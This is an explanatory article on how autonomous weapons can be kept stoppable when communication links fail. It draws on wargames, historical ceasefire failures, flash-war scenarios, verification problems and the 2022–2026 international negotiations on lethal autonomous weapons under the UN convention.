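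The players were evidently comfortable attacking with weapons that were usually out of contact, but the game did not examine how anyone would authorise each autonomous attack. Garlauskas's report acknowledges that American policy might be hard to satisfy when a drone cannot communicate with the person authorised to fire, and that the Hague rules on mines could add to the difficulty. The players never had to choose between a drone that halted and one that continued. A company that develops undersea drones paid for the game, although the Atlantic Council says that it kept control of the conclusions.

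### Peacetime caution and wartime choices

Officers risk nothing by expressing caution in a survey, and Lushenko acknowledges that the questionnaire did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. In danger, the wish to protect their own side can also lead people to choose either more human control or less. Ground controllers wanted a crewed aircraft most when their troops were under fire, since a bomb in the wrong place could kill them. The American team in Aquatic Tiger sent drones into the most dangerous waters to avoid losing submariners.

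In Iraq and Libya, British forces made different decisions about letting the Brimstone missile choose its own targets. Brimstone could select enemy vehicles by itself after a Tornado jet released it. During the war in Iraq, Royal Air Force commanders were under public pressure over civilian casualties and worried about international law, according to the Center for Public Integrity. They held the missile back and spent a year adding a mode that let pilots choose the targets. In Libya in 2011, two Tornados fired 22 Brimstones in autonomous mode at eight military vehicles that had been shelling a desert town. Observers saw seven in flames and presumed that the eighth had been destroyed.

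By then the pilots could have picked the targets themselves, so the Royal Air Force did not have to use the autonomous mode. It had rejected that mode for Iraq, where civilians were harder to avoid, but accepted it against a convoy in open desert. Asking the same commanders in a survey whether they trusted autonomous missiles, without specifying the location or target, would not have predicted either decision.

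Ukrainian units have since bought drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, and in 2003 an American officer took Patriot launchers off standby when a missile seemed to be coming. Researchers could test for similar behaviour in a war game. They could ask teams of officers to set a drone's lost-link behaviour before the game begins. Halfway through, as a team's losses mount, they could jam its drones and let the team change the setting. If they varied the losses and the number of civilians nearby, and repeated the game with enough teams, they could learn how many officers choose a halt rule and how many of those keep it.

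## Ceasefires and agreements to keep weapons stoppable

A ceasefire is an order to stop fighting at a set hour, and it has to reach everyone and everything that can still attack. Commanders struggled with this long before machines could choose targets, particularly at sea, where ships and submarines spent weeks out of contact. Autonomous weapons make the problem harder, and governments have begun to discuss rules for keeping them stoppable.

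### German submarines in May 1945

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as Germany's head of state, ordered German submarines to stop fighting and return to base. Late the next afternoon U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 people. American warships hunted the submarine overnight and sank it with all 55 men aboard. On the evening of 7 May, U-2336 sank two merchant ships, Sneland I and Avondale Park, near the mouth of the Firth of Forth in Scotland, killing nine. The same day U-1023 sank a Norwegian minesweeper in the English Channel, killing 22 of its crew.

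The order, the sinkings and the deaths are well documented, but what the crews knew is mostly guesswork. Some popular accounts claim that U-853's commander, Helmut Frömsdorf, missed the message, and others that he ignored it for the sake of a last success, but nobody aboard survived to confirm either claim. Emil Klusmeier, who commanded U-2336, reportedly said afterwards that he had not received the order, which may well be true, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

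The technical evidence does not settle the question either. Late in the war, German submarines could draw air for their engines through a tube while underwater and stay submerged for weeks, mostly out of radio contact. In April, American troops had also captured Goliath, Germany's most powerful transmitter for reaching submerged submarines. But a submarine normally had to come close to the surface to aim a torpedo through its periscope, and at that depth the crew could in principle have picked up a repeated broadcast.

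Other crews heard about the surrender but chose not to comply, which shows that an order can fail even when it arrives. The crew of U-977 put some men ashore in Norway and sailed to Argentina, where they arrived in August without having attacked anyone.

### A working link or an expiry date

A crew that misses a ceasefire order may learn of it another way, such as from a civilian radio station or from an enemy who signals instead of shooting. An autonomous weapon can't do this unless its designers provide a way. A ceasefire that covers these weapons therefore needs either a working link to each one or a time limit built in before launch.

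If weapons have time limits, a ceasefire can take effect without any message to them. The gap between signing and the start of the ceasefire must cover the time needed to tell every launch crew, plus the longest time limit on any weapon a crew might launch before hearing of the agreement. If it takes an hour to tell the crews and their drones stop attacking after 30 minutes, the ceasefire can begin 90 minutes after signing. If one side has undersea drones that can attack for 60 days, the ceasefire would have to wait two months unless that side finds a way to recall them.

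Diplomats used a similar method when news travelled by sailing ship. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States gave ships 12 days after ratification to stop capturing enemy vessels off the coast of North America, and up to 120 days in the most distant seas. Each side had to return any ship it captured after the deadline for that area. On 30 June 1815, 13 days after the last deadline, the American warship Peacock met the Nautilus, a brig of the British East India Company, near Java. The British commander said that the war was over. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and told him to lower his flag as proof. When he refused, the Peacock opened fire and killed several of his crew. Warrington later released the brig.

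The treaty's dates could not restrain a captain who had never seen the treaty. A timer in a drone avoids this problem because the drone carries it from the start. But a stop message raises the same suspicion Warrington had. The enemy could stop a drone that accepted such a message from anyone, so the drone's makers would require a coded message from its own side, and that message would have to reach the drone.

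Jamming may be less of an obstacle at the end of a war than during it. Two armies that want a ceasefire both benefit from letting each other's recall messages through, so they could agree to switch off their jammers an hour before it begins. Each could check the other's compliance with an ordinary radio receiver. This would not help with drones like the Russian ones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which had no antennas for contact with an operator. Small drones in flight soon run out of power, but undersea drones, mines and drones that land beside a road to wait for a vehicle can stay dangerous for much longer, so an expiry date matters most for them.

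An expiry date stops the weapon even if the war continues. This matters little for a drone whose battery is nearly flat, but a lot for an undersea drone guarding a strait. The undersea drone's commander would want a long limit, which is the setting most likely to leave it seeking targets after a ceasefire.

### The fear of a flash war

Autonomous weapons might also start or widen a war that no government wants. Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another.

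An invented example shows how this could happen. Two groups of armed drones meet, and one drone fires by mistake. The software on each side responds to any attack in five seconds by firing twice as many weapons as the other side just fired. After half a minute, the two sides have launched 127 weapons. After a minute, they would have launched more than 8,000, if they had that many. An officer who needs two minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and send a stand-down order would be far too late.

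If each side's software instead launches one weapon for each one the enemy launches, the same minute produces 13 launches. The reaction time is unchanged, so the danger comes from the rule for replying as much as from the speed. Designers could limit a flash war without a communications link, for example by making the drones stop after ten launches until a person approves more. An enemy that learned the limit could provoke ten launches and then attack freely. A rule that halts weapons when they lose their link has the same weakness, because an enemy can trigger the halt by jamming.

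*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that without shared limits "an escalatory spiral involving dire accidents and miscalculations" will probably follow soon. The evidence is thin. No flash war is known to have happened, and in RAND's wargame involving thinking machines, the players' own decisions explain the escalation at least as well as machine speed does. Physical weapons are also slower than share trades. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, which may give officers time to call it back if they can still reach it. Such a spiral is more plausible where the two sides are very close together or where missile defences have only seconds to respond.

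### No exchange above two armies

Stock exchanges use automatic pauses to stop runaway trading. During the crash of 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds in a heavily traded contract on the future value of American shares. The contract's price stabilised after the pause and began to recover. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

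The pause worked because every trade in the contract went through the exchange, which could detect the problem, stop all the traders at once and decide when trading resumed. No trader was disadvantaged by stopping before the others. Stock exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made that afternoon at absurd prices.

Two warring armies have no institution above them that can halt both sides' weapons. Each army sees only part of the fighting, and one that pauses alone may lose its forces while the other keeps shooting. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot switch off anyone's weapons, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto its resolutions. Nor can anyone undo an explosion afterward. Rival governments would have to agree on a halt beforehand, then either trust each other to comply or check that they had.

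### Rules for encounters between machines

In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit how many ships or missiles either side could have. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations.

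A version for drones might set a minimum distance from foreign warships and forbid drones to treat certain manoeuvres as an attack. It could also give governments an agreed way to report a malfunction. When a crewed ship comes too close, its captain can explain or apologise by radio. When a drone comes too close, the other side cannot easily tell whether someone ordered the approach, the software failed or the drone had lost its link. Governments already disagree over how to treat uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater research drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later.

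Hotlines help governments explain themselves to each other, but a president who promises by telephone to stop an attack still needs a communications link to the drones. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Geographic limits are easier to build into a machine. Governments could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of a strip along a border or a busy strait, and each side could load the boundary into its weapons before launch. A drone that has lost contact can still stay within its permitted area as long as its position reading is accurate. If an enemy spoofs its satellite navigation, the drone may cross the boundary while its software calculates that it is still well inside that area.

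### Checking and cheating

Two governments might both rather have all their drones halt when links fail than have none halt. Each would still do best if only the other side's drones halted, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Software makes cheating easy, because inspectors could find that a drone stops when its link fails, and its owners could load different software the next day. Armies would also be reluctant to let inspectors read the code, because it might reveal how to jam or deceive the drone.

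Agreements about visible behaviour are easier to check than agreements about settings:

| Undertaking | What the other side can observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep autonomous weapons out of an area | A drone inside the area | Spoofed navigation; disputes over whether a person was steering |
| Limit how long a weapon may attack | An attack after the limit, if the launch time is known | The owners can change the timer |
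| Limit automatic replies | The number of weapons fired | An enemy can exploit the limit |
| Build in a way to deactivate | Almost nothing until someone uses it | The link may be down |
| Switch off jammers before a ceasefire | Whether the jamming stops | One side may resume jamming |

Even a visible violation can be hard to interpret. If one drone out of a thousand crosses a boundary, the cause may be a malfunction, and if a government treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The annual meetings under the 1972 agreement helped with this problem because officers could discuss a dangerous incident without deciding that the other side had abandoned the rules. Armies at war have little patience for such meetings, so rules of this kind are more likely to work between rivals trying to avoid a war, such as China and the United States, than between countries already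 fighting, such as Russia and Ukraine.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has made the ability to stop a weapon part of its official position. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable ones. They are lethal, they work without human intervention or control throughout the task, and "once started there is no way to terminate the device". They also kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets, and they can evolve, learning from their surroundings and expanding their abilities beyond what people expect.

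If a weapon has to have all five characteristics, the definition covers almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A drone that searches for tanks and ignores buses does not kill indiscriminately, and one whose software stays fixed during its mission does not evolve. Nobody could have stopped the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was learning new abilities. That drone and Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would probably both fall outside the definition.

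The word "terminate" is also open to interpretation. The makers of a drone with a remote off-switch could say that people can terminate it, even if enemy jamming would block the signal for most of its mission. They might also argue that a drone with a timer can be terminated, because it will stop within the hour.

China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding, requiring that people always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A jammed drone that keeps attacking does not meet that standard, but the five-part test does not class it as unacceptable either. Many of the weapons most affected by lost communications fall between the two categories, and the paper leaves their status open. A government that wants to condemn other countries' autonomous weapons while developing its own would find that gap convenient, although China has not said this was its purpose.

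### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States preferred voluntary commitments. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

The first version said that states should design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended behaviour. The looser revision of November 2023 calls for safeguards against failures, including an ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Because deactivation is now only an example, a government could reasonably argue that a timer, or a navigation system that returns the drone to base, also meets the clause.

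Both versions of the clause concern unintended behaviour. A drone that keeps attacking enemy tanks an hour after a ceasefire because nobody could tell it to stop is doing what its designers intended. The fault lies in the communications or the planning, which the clause does not clearly cover.

Support for voluntary commitments has since weakened. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, more than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "Blueprint for Action", while China abstained. According to CIGI, only 35 of the 85 participating countries supported the follow-up agreement, meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States also stayed away from a three-day United Nations exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026.

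### The United Nations draft on deactivation

The main talks on a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the 1996 rules on landmine timers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

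The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December 2025, contained the clause most relevant to lost links. Under this clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have built-in mechanisms to destroy, disable or neutralise themselves.

Because the clause used "and/or", a state could satisfy it with only a remote off-switch, which is useless while the link is down, or only a self-destruct timer, which cannot respond to a ceasefire. The draft also did not specify what should trigger the self-destruct mechanism or how soon "timely" meant. The clause used "should", while the draft's prohibitions used stronger language.

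Other parts of the draft would limit a weapon that nobody could reach. They called for restrictions on what types of target it could attack, how long and over what area it could operate, and how many attacks it could make by itself. It could not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's intervention. The draft also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A commander who sends a drone to search a town for three days without contact would have trouble showing that its effects could be anticipated.

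The draft still included the deactivation requirement when the experts met for their last session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the elements the campaign group wanted states to keep.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari for EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's description of such a weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The word "capable" makes this description broader than the American directive, which depends on what people intend a weapon to do. A drone that normally waits for a pilot's approval, but can select and attack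 targets by itself if its link fails, would fit the description even while the link works. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chairman confirmed this approach before the experts adopted the report, explaining that the weapon's purpose or main function did not matter.

But the same explanation suggests that a weapon falls outside the description if people have chosen the specific target or group of targets. Any rule on deactivation would then exempt drones that use terminal guidance to reach a vehicle marked by a pilot, but not a drone told to find any tank in a valley, because its software chooses among the tanks.

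Sari raises the further difficulty that it may be unclear which part of an autonomous weapon has to be stoppable. The report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together", which could include a changing network of sensors, software and launchers. Switching off the software that selects targets at headquarters would stop a drone that depends on it, but not one that has lost contact and carries its own copy.

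### What governments want

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. That law forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so an army that lets a jammed drone wander through a city may already be breaking it. But the law does not specify how long a weapon may operate without contact or whether it needs an off-switch, so governments can disagree about nearly every practical case. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) suspects that the great powers have other motives, and writes that innovation, military advantage and great-power status "appear paramount".

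Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, accepted the September report but interpreted it narrowly. Its delegate said the references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Turkey also held that weapons could act by themselves within limits a person had authorised. Under that interpretation, a drone that loses its link could keep attacking inside its approved area until its approved time ran out.

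The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon may attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To show the danger of allowing other targets, the paper describes a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone whose link failed in between would have no way to register that the soldiers had got off. The December 2025 draft limited targets to military objects, but that limit was gone by August 2026.

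Most states that want a treaty favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, an approach that Switzerland defended in September. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks, counts more than 70 states willing to negotiate from the experts' draft in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), up from 42 that had jointly said so a year earlier. Support is broader in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

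Supporters made concessions to get the September report adopted. The chairman removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the weaker "should" might have diluted states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal but were prepared to work with the remaining text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

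### The decision of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what to do with the experts' work. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that about 100 states supported legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 won majority support early in the week, but by Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions combined binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a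 proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that this starts the drafting of international rules after more than a decade of discussion, and that the work will continue until 2028. Løvold considers the result a defeat because Russia and the United States can still veto any move towards binding rules. This describes the consensus rule fairly, but the decision does not rule out a binding protocol, and states that resisted any drafting have now agreed to take part.

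The decision left open whether the instrument will be legally binding and whether it will prohibit any weapons. Governments also have yet to agree on what a duty to keep weapons stoppable would require when communications are lost. The American-led declaration lists deactivation as one possible safeguard, and China objects to weapons that nobody can terminate, so neither country should find it hard to accept an off-switch in principle. A mandatory time limit or self-destruct mechanism would be a greater concession, because it would also stop weapons that were still useful. Some campaigners now want to negotiate outside the convention, where a majority could adopt stricter rules without Russia's consent. Russia and the United States could then stay out, as both did when other governments banned anti-personnel mines.
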